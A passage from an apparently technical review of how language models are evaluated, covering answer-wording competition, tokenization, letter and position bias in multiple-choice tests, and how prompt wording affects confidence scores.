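| text-davinci-003 | 48 / 5 | 64 / 95 | 65 / 100 | 53 |

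Showing the options greatly raised every model's listed mass. When the prompt contained only the question, every model met the no-effect condition on at most 20% of the questions in each dataset. When the prompt also included lettered options and two worked examples, the three models with further training met it on more than 95% of the questions in each dataset, so competition among wordings could have changed very few of their answers.

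Accuracy followed a different pattern, rising by 17 to 20 points for FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, changing little for the two davinci models, and falling for OPT 30B and curie. The fall was much larger on CommonsenseQA. OPT 30B scored 57% there when given only the question and 18%, slightly below chance, when given lettered options, even though its listed mass rose from under 2% to 97%. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that a bare question may suit these base models because it is closest to the text prediction they were built for.

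They also measured the effects of seeing the options and seeing the question separately. On MMLU, showing the options without the question raised the average listed mass from 0% to 67%. Adding the question raised it by only about 3 more points but raised accuracy by about 12. The listed mass therefore mainly reflects whether the model has picked up which strings are allowed, which makes it a useful check on the format but a poor guide to whether the model knows the answer.

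### Why a better score does not prove that competition was the cause

Dividing by the neutral probability nearly always helped when the prompt contained only the question. On MMLU with one worked example, it raised accuracy for all six models, by 1 to 6 points. When the prompt also listed the answer options, it often lowered the stronger models' accuracy, and text-davinci-003 fell from 65% to 53%. Wiegreffe and colleagues also tried putting the options in the neutral prompt, but this worked less well than leaving them out.

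This pattern would be expected if dividing corrected for competition, since visible options leave little competition to correct. But dividing can change an answer even when there is no competition. Suppose a question has two options, "water" with probability .60 and "heavy water" with .40, and the model never uses any other wording, so the listed mass is 1 and the competition is zero. If the neutral probabilities are .06 and .01, dividing by them gives ratios of 10 and 40, which switches the answer to "heavy water". If that is the right answer, accuracy goes up, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that competition had been the problem.

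Adding up the probability of each meaning class and picking the largest total would remove the competition between wordings. Domain-conditional PMI doesn't do this, and Wiegreffe and colleagues see no general reason why it should pick the same option. It also introduces a new bias against options that answer many different questions, such as "water", because their high neutral probability lowers their score.

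One of their results shows that dividing can improve accuracy for reasons other than removing competition. On OpenBookQA with lettered options and four worked examples, it raised curie's accuracy from 26% to 42%. But curie already met the no-effect condition on 91% of these questions, so removing competition could have changed its answer on at most 9% of them, which would explain at most 9 points of the 16-point gain.

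Whatever the cause, they recommend leaving out the options and dividing by the neutral probability for base models, and using lettered options without division for instruction-tuned models. They caution that they can't tell how much of the difference came from instruction tuning, because their study lacked matched pairs of models with and without it.

### Different ways of splitting the same string

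Even a single string can have several forms for a model, because the same characters can come from different sequences of tokens. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, normally splits "Tokens" into "Tok" and "ens", but "Tok", "en" and "s" spell the same word. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, count 52 possible splittings of this one word. The full probability of a string is the sum over all of them:

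$$P(\text{string}) = \sum_{\text{splittings } t} P(t).$$

Evaluators usually compute only the term for the standard splitting, which the model's tokenizer produces. Geh and colleagues prove that computing the full sum is #P-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Researchers therefore estimate the sum, usually by importance sampling. They draw splittings that spell the right string and weight each one to correct for its probability of being drawn.

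For most short answers, the other splittings hold little probability, because developers usually train models only on standard splittings. Geh and colleagues evaluated question-answering strings and found none whose estimated total probability was meaningfully higher than that of the standard splitting alone. They found exceptions elsewhere, such as the made-up word "Hypnopaturist". The standard splitting held only .0004 of that word's probability, and a splitting that differs in where one letter goes held .9948. Using only the standard splitting would underestimate the word's probability by a factor of about 2,500.

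In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) used GPT-2 and BLOOM, a multilingual model, to measure the gap between the probability of a longer text's standard splitting into tokens and its full probability, summed over all splittings. Including the other splittings usually changed the log-probability by less than 0.5%, though the change reached 2% for GPT-2 on transcribed speech. On Wikipedia text, GPT-2's gap averaged .005 bits per character. At that rate, the full probability of a 20-character answer would be about 7% higher than the probability of its standard splitting. Long, rare words such as "temnospondyls" contribute much more to the gap than common words, which contribute almost nothing.

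These estimates may be somewhat low. In *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) found that importance sampling often significantly underestimates the total for Llama 2 and Gemma 3, an open model from Google. But they too found that the standard splitting has most of the probability, and that much of the rest belongs to splittings that differ from it only slightly, such as by breaking one token in two.

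The share is much larger for long texts that a model writes freely. In *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that forbidding non-standard splittings improved Llama 3.1 8B's fit to text by about 1.4 bits per string. In their theory, this gain equals $-\log_2 Z$, where $Z$ is the share of generated strings that use only standard splittings, so $Z$ is about $2^{-1.4}$, or 38%. This is compatible with the small gaps for short answers, because a long text gives the model many chances to use a non-standard splitting, and a single one excludes the text from $Z$. Geh and colleagues also report that most of the non-standard outputs they examined were not ordinary English, and many contained code or Unicode characters.

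Including the other ways to split an answer into tokens can slightly improve accuracy. In three question-answering tests, Geh and colleagues gained an average of 1.5 points with Llama 2 and 0.7 with Gemma. The gains appeared before their estimates had converged to the full sum, so they don't show that the standard splitting leaves out much of the probability. The less common splittings may carry extra information about which answer is right.

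How the prompt is split into tokens also matters. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026), Jain, Day and Can randomly broke some of a prompt's tokens into smaller ones without changing its characters. In OLMo-2 7B, an open model, the resulting differences in most of the internal layers shrank during training but did not disappear. The instruction-tuned version solved some programming problems only when the prompt was re-split, though it did worse overall that way. An invisible change to the prompt can therefore alter the model's answer, and adding up the probabilities of the answer's possible splittings would not correct for that. The experiment doesn't measure how much probability an answer's other splittings hold.

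### Models that see the options

Tests of current models usually include the answer options in the prompt. In the MMLU prompt that Jain and colleagues used in 2026, for example, the question comes with four lettered options, and the system instruction is to give the answer without explanation. The evaluator takes the first token the model generates and counts it as wrong if it isn't A, B, C or D.

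Wording competition should rarely matter in such a test. With lettered options and one worked example, all six models that Wiegreffe and colleagues studied put more than 97% of their probability on the letters, and text-davinci-003 did so with no examples. Those models are now old, and neither this study nor Holtzman's covers models that reason at length before answering. Later instruction-tuned models have had more practice with such formats, though, so the total probability they put on the letters is probably high too. An evaluator who has access to token probabilities can check this total. Even if it is high, the remaining errors could come from missing knowledge or from a preference for certain letters.

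Competing wordings remain a problem when the evaluator scores a string that the model was not given, such as the reference answer to an open question. Dividing each candidate answer's probability by its neutral probability may rank the candidates better, but the ratio can exceed 1 and is not a measure of confidence.

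## Experiments on answer letters and option order

Lettered options largely remove the competition between wordings, but a letter's probability depends on more than the answer it stands for. A model may give some letters higher probability than others, whatever answers they stand for (letter bias). It may also give an option higher probability because of its place in the list, such as first or last (position bias).

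*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small open model from Microsoft. The question asks what type of energy a radiator gives off, and the options are heat, light, solar and electrical. The model answered A when A was heat, and it still answered A when the researchers rotated the options so that A was electrical, then solar, then light. In those three orders, heat had .44, .44 and .32 of the probability on the letters, and A had all the rest. So the model put a lot of probability on heat, but a preference for A was enough to change its answer.

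### Moving the right answers and changing the labels

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models of the time on three multiple-choice tests. In one experiment they moved the right answer to every MMLU question to the same letter. This shouldn't affect a model that attends only to content, but it changed accuracy a lot, as these four models show (in percent):

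| Model | Original order | All A | All B | All C | All D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon-Instruct 40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

LLaMA 30B was 14 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo in the original order, but 3 points ahead when every right answer was A. The favoured letter differed between models, even within one family trained on the same data, so the frequency of each letter in the training data can't be the whole explanation.

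In an ordinary test A always comes first, so these results could come from letter bias or position bias. To tell the two apart, Zheng and colleagues computed accuracy separately for the questions whose right answer was A, B, C and D, and took the standard deviation of the four figures. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU it was 5.5 points. They then shuffled the letters, so that the first option might be labelled C. If the bias were only towards positions, the differences between letters should have disappeared, but the standard deviation was still 5.1. It fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, so the letters caused most of this model's bias.

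Removing the letters slightly increased the bias of Llama 2 70B, however, from 4.1 to 4.9 points, which suggests that its letter bias and position bias had partly cancelled out. For the open models, Zheng and colleagues also switched from letter probabilities to length-normalised probabilities of the full options, which brought the difficulties of scoring strings back into the comparison. Average accuracy across all 20 models fell by 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 on CommonsenseQA. The result for GPT-3.5 Turbo is easier to interpret, because it wrote its answers out and its accuracy barely changed.

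Prompting didn't help much. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order left the standard deviation at 6.1 points, and asking it to reason step by step left it at 4.5.

### Estimating a letter prior and dividing it out

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a correction, called PriDe. It assumes that the probability of a letter is the product of two things: a letter prior, which is the model's preference for that letter, and a content term, which is its preference for the option shown there. For a given order of the options,

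$$P(\text{letter } i) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\text{prior}(i)\times\text{content}(\text{option shown at } i),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method assumes that reordering the options changes neither the prior nor the content terms.

To estimate the prior, the evaluator asks a question once for each rotation of its $K$ options, so that every option appears once at every letter. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging over the rotations gives

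$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{\text{rotations}}\log P(\text{letter } i) = \log \text{prior}(i) + C.$$

The constant $C$ is the same for every letter because each option appears exactly once under each letter. Exponentiating the averages and rescaling them to add up to 1 therefore gives the prior without using the right answers.

In an invented example with two options, the model's prior is .60 for A and .40 for B, and its content terms are .55 for Canberra and .45 for Sydney.

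| Order | P(A) | P(B) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Canberra, B Sydney | .647 | .353 | Canberra |
| A Sydney, B Canberra | .551 | .449 | Sydney |

The geometric mean of each letter's two probabilities is .597 for A and .398 for B. Rescaled to sum to 1, these give a prior of .60 for A and .40 for B. Dividing the second row by this prior gives .918 for Sydney and 1.122 for Canberra, or .45 and .55 after rescaling. The corrected answer is Canberra in both orders.

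Running every rotation of every question multiplies the computation by the number of options. Zheng and colleagues' method, PriDe, instead estimates the prior on 5% of the questions and applies the average to the rest, which adds only 15% to the computation for a four-option test. On ARC-Challenge, PriDe lowered the standard deviation across letters by an average of 5.6 points and raised accuracy by 1.3. Averaging each option's probability over all four rotations of every question lowered the standard deviation by 8.6 points and raised accuracy by 5.7, but took four times as much computation as a normal test. PriDe also failed for some models. On MMLU, it cut the standard deviation from 8.5 to 3.6 points for LLaMA 30B but raised it from 4.1 to 5.7 for Llama 2 70B.

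The estimated prior doesn't distinguish letter bias from position bias, because A is first in every rotation. This is fine if the correction is only used on lists whose letters are in alphabetical order.

Contextual calibration, an earlier method that Zhao and colleagues proposed for GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), estimates the prior without any real questions. *SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) describes it as replacing the input with an uninformative one such as "N/A", recording which answers the model still gives higher probability, and correcting later predictions accordingly. Holtzman and colleagues did something similar for wordings when they divided by a neutral probability. However, a model may treat "N/A" differently from a real question, and Ok and colleagues cite work in which such content-free estimates made results worse. PriDe avoids this problem by using real questions.

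Jeong and colleagues also showed that moving the right answers to different positions can change a model's score substantially. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, scored 67.0% on MMLU with the usual arrangement, but 53.3% when they put the right answers only in positions the model seldom chose.

### Splitting the bias into flips and skew

A single bias score can conflate how often a model changes its answer when the options move with how strongly those changes favour one letter. A model that rarely changes its answer, but always in favour of A, can score the same as one that changes its answer constantly with only a mild lean towards A. In October 2026, Ok and colleagues derived an exact formula that separates the two quantities.

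They ask each question once for every rotation of its options and record which letter the model picks. The pooled bias is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all these answers, which is zero if the model picks every letter equally often. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen content changes between rotations. The positional skew is the standard deviation of the letters' shares among the answers to those questions only. Then

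$$\text{pooled bias} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{positional skew}.$$

Suppose a model always picks Canberra. As the options rotate, Canberra appears once at A, once at B, once at C and once at D, so the question adds one answer to every letter and can't make the totals uneven. Only questions that flip can do that. If $f$ is the list of letter shares over all answers, $g$ is the same list for flipping questions, and there are $K$ options, then for every letter

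$$f - \frac{1}{K} = \text{flip rate}\times\left(g - \frac{1}{K}\right),$$

and taking the standard deviation of both sides gives the formula.

For instance, take two models that each answer ten four-option questions in all four rotations, which makes 40 answers per model:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that flip | 2 | 8 |
| Answers to those questions | A 8, B 0, C 0, D 0 | A 14, B 6, C 6, D 6 |
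| All 40 answers | A 16, B 8, C 8, D 8 | A 16, B 8, C 8, D 8 |
| Flip rate | .20 | .80 |
| Positional skew | .433 | .108 |
| Pooled bias | .087 | .087 |

The first model gives the same answer to eight questions however the options are arranged, while the second does so for only two. Counting letters alone would not reveal this difference, because the two models' totals are identical.

The formula is arithmetic and holds for any model, as long as every option appears equally often at every letter. It doesn't explain why a model flips or leans towards a letter. To investigate this, Ok and colleagues measured both factors in 41 versions of open models from seven families, on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options. They counted the most probable option letter as the model's answer, though the model might answer differently in a full reply.

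### Flips as a sign of content uncertainty

Across the pairs of models and benchmarks, the flip rate tended to be lower where accuracy was higher, with a rank correlation of −.95. The skew was more weakly correlated with accuracy, at −.33.

Part of the first correlation is automatic. If a question flips, the model got at least one of its rotations wrong, because only one option is right. Few questions can therefore flip when accuracy is high. At 95% accuracy with four options, at most 20% of questions can flip. But this limit disappears at 75% accuracy or below, and Ok and colleagues still found a correlation of −.88 in that range.

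They also measured the gap between the probabilities of the two leading letters for each question in its original order. Questions that flipped tended to have smaller gaps than questions that didn't, with a median AUROC of .85. The gap still predicted flips among questions that the model got wrong in every order (.76), so it doesn't merely separate easy questions from hard ones.

The two-option example suggests why. The model there preferred A to B by 1.5 to 1 but Canberra to Sydney by only .55 to .45, or 1.22 to 1, so its answer changed with the order. If the content terms had been .70 and .30, or 2.33 to 1, the same letter bias would have lowered Canberra's probability to .61 in the second order, and the model would still have chosen it. A letter bias changes the answer only when it is stronger than the model's preference between the options.

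A change in the model's answer when the options are reordered is therefore partly a sign of content uncertainty, even though only the format has changed. An evaluator who treats such changes purely as formatting noise and keeps only the corrected answer discards useful evidence that the model had no strong preference.

Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025) found support for this with a more direct manipulation, using models that take images as well as text. In *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, they asked models to match a picture, for example of a bird, with one of four descriptions, and varied how much the wrong descriptions resembled the right one. LLaVA-v1.5-13B chose letters fairly evenly when the wrong options described unrelated things. When the wrong options described very similar birds, it chose A nearly three times as often as A was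 right, even when A came last in the list. The picture and the right description were the same in both cases, so the similarity of the options is a likely cause.

Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, saw a similar pattern in three small language models when they measured how much each option's probability varied across different option orders. For all three models, the variation was greatest on a set of medical questions, and that set was also the hardest of the four for two of them.

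Although a flip is a reason to doubt an answer, the absence of a flip is only weak evidence that the answer is right, because a model can consistently give the same wrong answer. The gap between the leading letters was also much worse at distinguishing flipping questions from consistently wrong ones (.70) than from consistently right ones (.88).

The skew behaved more like a pure formatting effect. Ok and colleagues used PriDe to estimate each model's letter prior on 5% of the questions, then measured the skew on the rest. Answers that flipped tended towards the letters the prior favoured. Dividing by the prior lowered the skew, while dividing by the same prior with its letters shuffled raised it. Neither division changed the flip rate much.

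### What the corrections change

Ok and colleagues compared PriDe with a method that asks each question twice, with the options in a given order and then in reverse. The method multiplies each option's two probabilities and picks the option with the largest product. The table shows averages for benchmarks with at least three options. "Accuracy range" is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy obtained by putting all the right answers at one letter. "Rank reversals" is the share of model pairs whose order on a benchmark reverses when the options are rotated. The last column is the change in the share of questions on which a model gives the same wrong answer in every rotation.

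| Correction | Flip rate | Skew | Accuracy range (points) | Rank reversals | Accuracy (points) | Consistently wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7 | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Order and its reverse | −42% | −24% | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then order and its reverse | −42% | −37% | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe mostly lowers the skew. It stopped the answers to some questions from flipping, but nearly as many others started to flip. Combining an order with its reverse mostly lowers the flip rate. The two methods have similar effects on the accuracy range, but only combining orders made the ranking of models more stable.

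Reversing the options swaps A with D and B with C, so whether this removes a letter bias depends on how the bias varies across the letters. If a model favours A, B, C and D in the ratio 8:4:2:1, multiplying an option's probabilities from the two orders gives a bias of 8 × 1 for options that move between A and D and 4 × 2 for those that move between B and C. These are equal, so the bias cancels. If the ratio is 2:1:1:1, the products are 2 and 1, and the first and last options keep an advantage. Ok and colleagues confirmed this by adding artificial preferences to the models' scores. A preference that changed steadily from A to D left the combined answers unchanged, but a preference for outer over inner letters remained almost entirely. PriDe removed most of both biases.

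The last column shows a downside of making answers more stable. When combining the two orders stopped an answer from flipping, the model settled on a wrong option about two times in five. In nine out of ten of these cases, the model had already chosen that wrong option more often than any other, so the error usually wasn't an accident of the method. Guda and colleagues report a starker case, in which averaging over many orders made the answers of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, fully consistent on ARC-Challenge but lowered the model's accuracy from 55% to 45%.

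Their results for PriDe are also less favourable. Across their three models and four benchmarks, PriDe reduced the spread in accuracy across letters by an average of 24%, but it nearly tripled the variation in each option's probability between orders. Ok and colleagues found no such increase in the flip rate in a much larger set of models. The two measures differ because probabilities can change a lot without changing which option is most probable, but neither study gives a reason to expect PriDe to make individual answers stable.

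### How a network gets from an answer to its letter

Researchers have also studied the internal mechanisms models use to produce the answer letter. Most of this work concerns attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one.

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. They ended the prompt with an opening bracket so that the model wouldn't spread its probability over near-identical tokens for the same letter. They found "correct letter" attention heads, which attend to the letter of the right option and raise that letter's probability. These heads depend on others that bring information from the right option's text to the end of the prompt. The correct letter heads appeared to work partly by tracking an option's place in the list, such as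 "third item", but this only partially explained their behaviour when the researchers replaced A to D with random letters.

Smaller versions of Chinchilla seem to have lacked the second step. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% on MMLU when evaluators compared the probabilities of the letters, about the same as guessing, and 32% when they compared those of the full answers. The large version scored 68% with letters and 65% with full answers. The smaller version apparently had some knowledge that comparing letters didn't reveal.

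Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, tested this separation with a task that needs no outside knowledge. A typical prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours. Every model they tried could write "yellow", but some couldn't reliably give its letter. Between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, OLMo 7B's accuracy on the letters rose from near chance to near 100%, while some of its scores on harder tests were still poor. A model can thus give the wrong letter because it fails to connect the answer to its label.

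To find where the connection happens, they used activation patching. They ran a model on a question whose right answer was at B and saved its internal state at one layer. They then ran it on the same question with the right answer at A, inserted the saved state, and checked whether the model switched to B. In the instruction-tuned OLMo, which has 32 layers, the switch came at layer 24, mainly because of a single attention head. Later layers then raised the probability of the chosen letter. When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, the middle layers first gave some probability to A, B, C or D, which weren't in the prompt, and the model changed to the right labels only at layer 29. This is good evidence that familiar letters get some probability just because they are familiar, at least in that model and in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which did the same.

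Later work is consistent with this account. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) contrasts heads that attend to the content of the options with the letter-copying heads that Lieberum and colleagues found. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) treats the process as two stages, first selecting an answer and then binding it to a symbol. In models that answer questions about images, *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) found that accuracy was higher with label sets that drew more decisive attention from the copying heads.

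These studies explain how a letter's probability can be wrong even when the model has picked the right content, but not how often this happens. Wiegreffe and colleagues traced the layers mainly on questions the models answered correctly. Nobody has matched the letter priors that PriDe estimates to particular attention heads in the 41 models Ok and colleagues tested.

### Letter bias in recent models

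The open models in that study have 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and include Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 2 and smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. A cautious statistical test found uneven letter choices in nearly two fifths of the model-benchmark pairs. On *MORABLES*, a test on the morals of fables (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025), the choice of labels had little effect on scores, but some open models still favoured particular letters.

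Ok and colleagues also tested three closed models from OpenAI on 535 MMLU questions. These models can give different answers to an identical prompt, so the researchers asked one order twice and compared the disagreement with that between different orders:

| Model | Same order, asked twice | Different orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

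Of the three models, only GPT-6 Luna changed its answers clearly more often when the options moved than when they stayed in place. Without the repeated order, an evaluator would have attributed all of its 21% disagreement to the reordering, but most of it appears even when the prompt doesn't change. The cautious test found no preference for any letter in any of the models. That is a large improvement on GPT-3.5 Turbo, though 535 questions are too few to rule out a small bias. Letter bias also tends to appear on questions that a model finds hard, so a model with none on MMLU could still have some on a harder test.

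## Experiments that reword the prompt

Besides the letters and order of the options, prompts vary in spacing, capitalization, punctuation and the wording of the instruction. These variations shouldn't affect which answer a model gives, but they often did in 2023 models.

### Spaces, capitals and colons

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a set of rules for generating equivalent prompt formats. Given a layout such as "Passage: … || Answer: …", the rules change the case of the field names, the punctuation after them, the spacing between fields and the style of numbering, but not the words. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and recorded the gap between the best and worst accuracy.

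The median gap was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The format could also change which model scored higher. If either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points in one format, it had a 14% chance of trailing by at least 2 points in another.

Most of these results come from ranking the permitted answers by probability, so a new format could lower accuracy either by changing which answer the model favours or just by moving probability between strings. Separating these two effects requires an experiment that holds the answer fixed.

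### The same answer after different prompts

The average scores of .149 and .732 mentioned earlier come from such an experiment by Kim and Kang. They tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets, which gave 20 model-dataset pairs. The original prompt told the models to write a short guess after the label "Guess:" and then a probability. Kim and Kang kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and recomputed only the answer's token score (its length-normalised probability) after different prompts.

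The token score's AUROC averaged .568 after a bare question and .757 after the original prompt, and it was higher with the original prompt in all 20 pairs. Stated confidence had an AUROC of .702 throughout. An evaluator would therefore conclude that stated confidence picks out errors better than the token score when using the bare question, but worse when using the original prompt.

Rescaling can't explain this rise, because it would leave the order of the scores unchanged. Some right answers must have overtaken wrong ones. For example, a right answer might go from .05 to .90 while a wrong one goes from .10 to .60. One likely reason is that, given a bare question, the model is more likely to use a full sentence for some answers than for others, and asking for a short guess would remove much of that difference.

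To find out which part of the prompt mattered, Kim and Kang added its parts one at a time, with either "Answer:" or "Guess:" just before the answer:

| Instruction | AUROC, "Answer:" | AUROC, "Guess:" | Mean score, "Answer:" | Mean score, "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | .549 | .611 | .185 | .229 |
| Plus a request for only a short guess | .722 | .719 | .562 | .582 |
| Original prompt without the probability request | .742 | .759 | .608 | .663 |
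| Full original prompt | .709 | .757 | .612 | .732 |

Asking for a short guess made the most difference, adding .17 to the AUROC with "Answer:" and .11 with "Guess:". Asking for a probability didn't improve the ranking with either label, though it raised the average score with "Guess:" from .663 to .732. The effect of each part depends on what is already in the prompt, so no part accounts for a fixed share of the total.

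The improvement could also have come from how the answers were produced. The models had written them in response to the original confidence prompt, always choosing the most probable next token, which gave the answers an advantage after that prompt. Kim and Kang therefore repeated the test with answers that the models wrote when asked only for a short guess. The AUROC for these answers was .573 after a bare question, .775 after the short-guess prompt and .730 after the original confidence prompt. So most of the improvement appeared even with a prompt that hadn't produced the answers.

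The multiple-choice results also suggest that competing wordings caused much of the shift. When every prompt included lettered options and an instruction to answer with a letter, the average change in AUROC was only .043, compared with .189 in the main experiment. Calibration still changed a lot for one model, Qwen3.5-9B. In four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, the AUROC for free-text answers rose on every dataset. In base models it rose in only 9 of 20 cases, but many of their replies were not in the requested format and were excluded from the analysis.

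Average calibration error was almost the same after the bare question (.309) and the original prompt (.308), but the errors were usually in opposite directions. The average token score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 pairs after the bare question, and above accuracy in all 20 after the original prompt. A rule such as "send anything below .5 for review" would flag very different numbers of answers under the two prompts.

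Stated confidence also depended on the form of the answer. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, lists several accepted forms of each answer. When Kim and Kang supplied the main form instead of the first listed alternative, the models' stated confidence rose by .114 on average, although both forms were correct. Across all four datasets, a correct answer received only .056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model.

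### Rewordings that ask for the same kind of answer

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict these results. It tested ten confidence scores on 11 models, using ten versions of the instruction and leaving the questions unchanged. It measures robustness as one minus the average standard deviation of a score across the versions. The robustness of the answer string's probability was .94 on science questions and .95 on questions about less well-known facts, so the average standard deviations were about .06 and .05. Kim and Kang's two averages, .149 and .732, have a standard deviation of .29.

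The prompts explain much of the difference. All ten of Xia and colleagues' instructions asked for a concise answer, with phrases such as "give ONLY the answer", so none invited a full sentence. Kim and Kang also found a smaller effect when both prompts asked for a short guess, with the AUROC gap between stated confidence and the token score changing by .050 on average instead of .189.

The robustness measure also excludes any version of the instruction that changed the answer's meaning. It therefore shows only whether confidence stays the same when the meaning does, and leaves out the cases where rewording matters most.

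A score can also be robust because it ignores the answer. In one simulation, Xia and colleagues gave every answer to a question the same confidence, equal to the chance of getting that question right. This score had an ECE of .01 and an AUROC of .83, but it couldn't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. So they also measured sensitivity by sampling ten answers, grouping them by meaning, and comparing confidence in the largest group with confidence in the smallest, allowing for differences within the largest group. Sensitivity on the same two datasets was .17 and .20 for string probability, but .03 and .07 for stated confidence.

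Robustness and sensitivity both depend on the scale of the scores. Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits a curve to make scores match accuracy, squeezed the string-probability scores closer together. This raised robustness to .99 and cut sensitivity to .04, but left average AUROC unchanged on both datasets. Comparing AUROC across prompts, as Kim and Kang did, avoids this dependence on scale.

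### Splitting the variance between paraphrases

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, reworded the question itself and let the model answer afresh each time. One of their questions is "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?", which they paraphrase as "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" If $Y$ is the answer and $\theta$ is the paraphrase, the law of total variance gives

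$$\text{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\text{Var}(Y \mid \theta)] + \text{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \theta]).$$

The first term on the right is the variance of the answers to a single paraphrase, averaged over paraphrases. The second is the variance of the average answer across paraphrases.

Suppose $Y$ is 1 if the model gives the right name, Campbell-Bannerman, and 0 otherwise. Here are three invented models with two paraphrases each:

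| Chance of the right name, paraphrase 1 | Chance of the right name, paraphrase 2 | Within paraphrases | Between paraphrases | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .70 | .70 | .21 | 0 | .21 |
| .90 | .50 | .17 | .04 | .21 |
| 1.00 | .40 | .12 | .09 | .21 |

All three models give the right name 70% of the time overall, but wording matters only for the last two. Cox and colleagues turn each real answer into a list of numbers based on how its meaning relates to the other answers, then add up the variances of those numbers. Different wordings of an answer should get similar numbers, so both terms of the split mainly measure content uncertainty. The split shows how much of it appears only when the question's wording changes.

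With GPT-3.5 and a budget of 12 answers per question, using several paraphrases made total variance a better predictor of errors. On TriviaQA, its AUROC rose from .835 with 12 answers to one wording to .874 with three answers to each of four wordings. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it rose from .692 to .720 with six wordings. The AUROC of semantic entropy also rose, from .801 to .831 on TriviaQA with four wordings, so the gain doesn't depend on Cox and colleagues' new measure. More random sampling can also improve AUROC, but in their experiments it lowered accuracy, whereas paraphrasing did not.

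Small samples exaggerate the variance between paraphrases, because averages of a few answers differ by chance. With $n$ answers per paraphrase, differences between paraphrases account for about $1/n$ of the total variance even if wording has no effect. For the chat version of Llama 2 7B, this share was 46% on TriviaQA, with three answers to each of four paraphrases. Chance alone would produce about 33%, so only about 13 percentage points suggest a real effect of wording.

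Cox and colleagues call the variance between paraphrases epistemic and the variance within paraphrases aleatoric, but these labels can mislead. If a model doesn't know who succeeded Balfour and picks at random among five names, with the same odds for every paraphrase, all the variance is within paraphrases. They would classify it as aleatoric even though it comes from missing knowledge.

### Input, knowledge and decoding

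Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, tried to measure missing knowledge separately. They computed semantic entropy for each of three sets of five answers. For input uncertainty, the model answered five paraphrases of the question, choosing the most probable token at each step. For knowledge uncertainty, five versions of the model, each with slightly different extra training, answered the original question. For decoding uncertainty, one model answered the original question five times with random sampling.

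The table shows how well each score predicted wrong answers, measured by AUROC. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Test | Model | Input | Knowledge | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | .705 | .499 | .731 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma 3 27B | .761 | .498 | .636 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | .518 | .598 | .533 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 27B | .334 | .500 | .383 |

Input and decoding uncertainty both helped predict errors on TriviaQA, and they worked better together. The model was wrong on 17% of questions when both were low and on 83% when both were high. Knowledge uncertainty, which is meant to detect gaps in factual knowledge, did no better than chance. The five versions shared a starting model and training data, so they may have had the same gaps.

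The GSM8K results are hard to trust because the calibration errors were between .81 and .93. Errors that large would require uncertainty scores near zero when nearly every answer was marked wrong, or near one when nearly every answer was marked right. The most likely explanation is a fault in how the researchers marked long solutions or grouped them by meaning.

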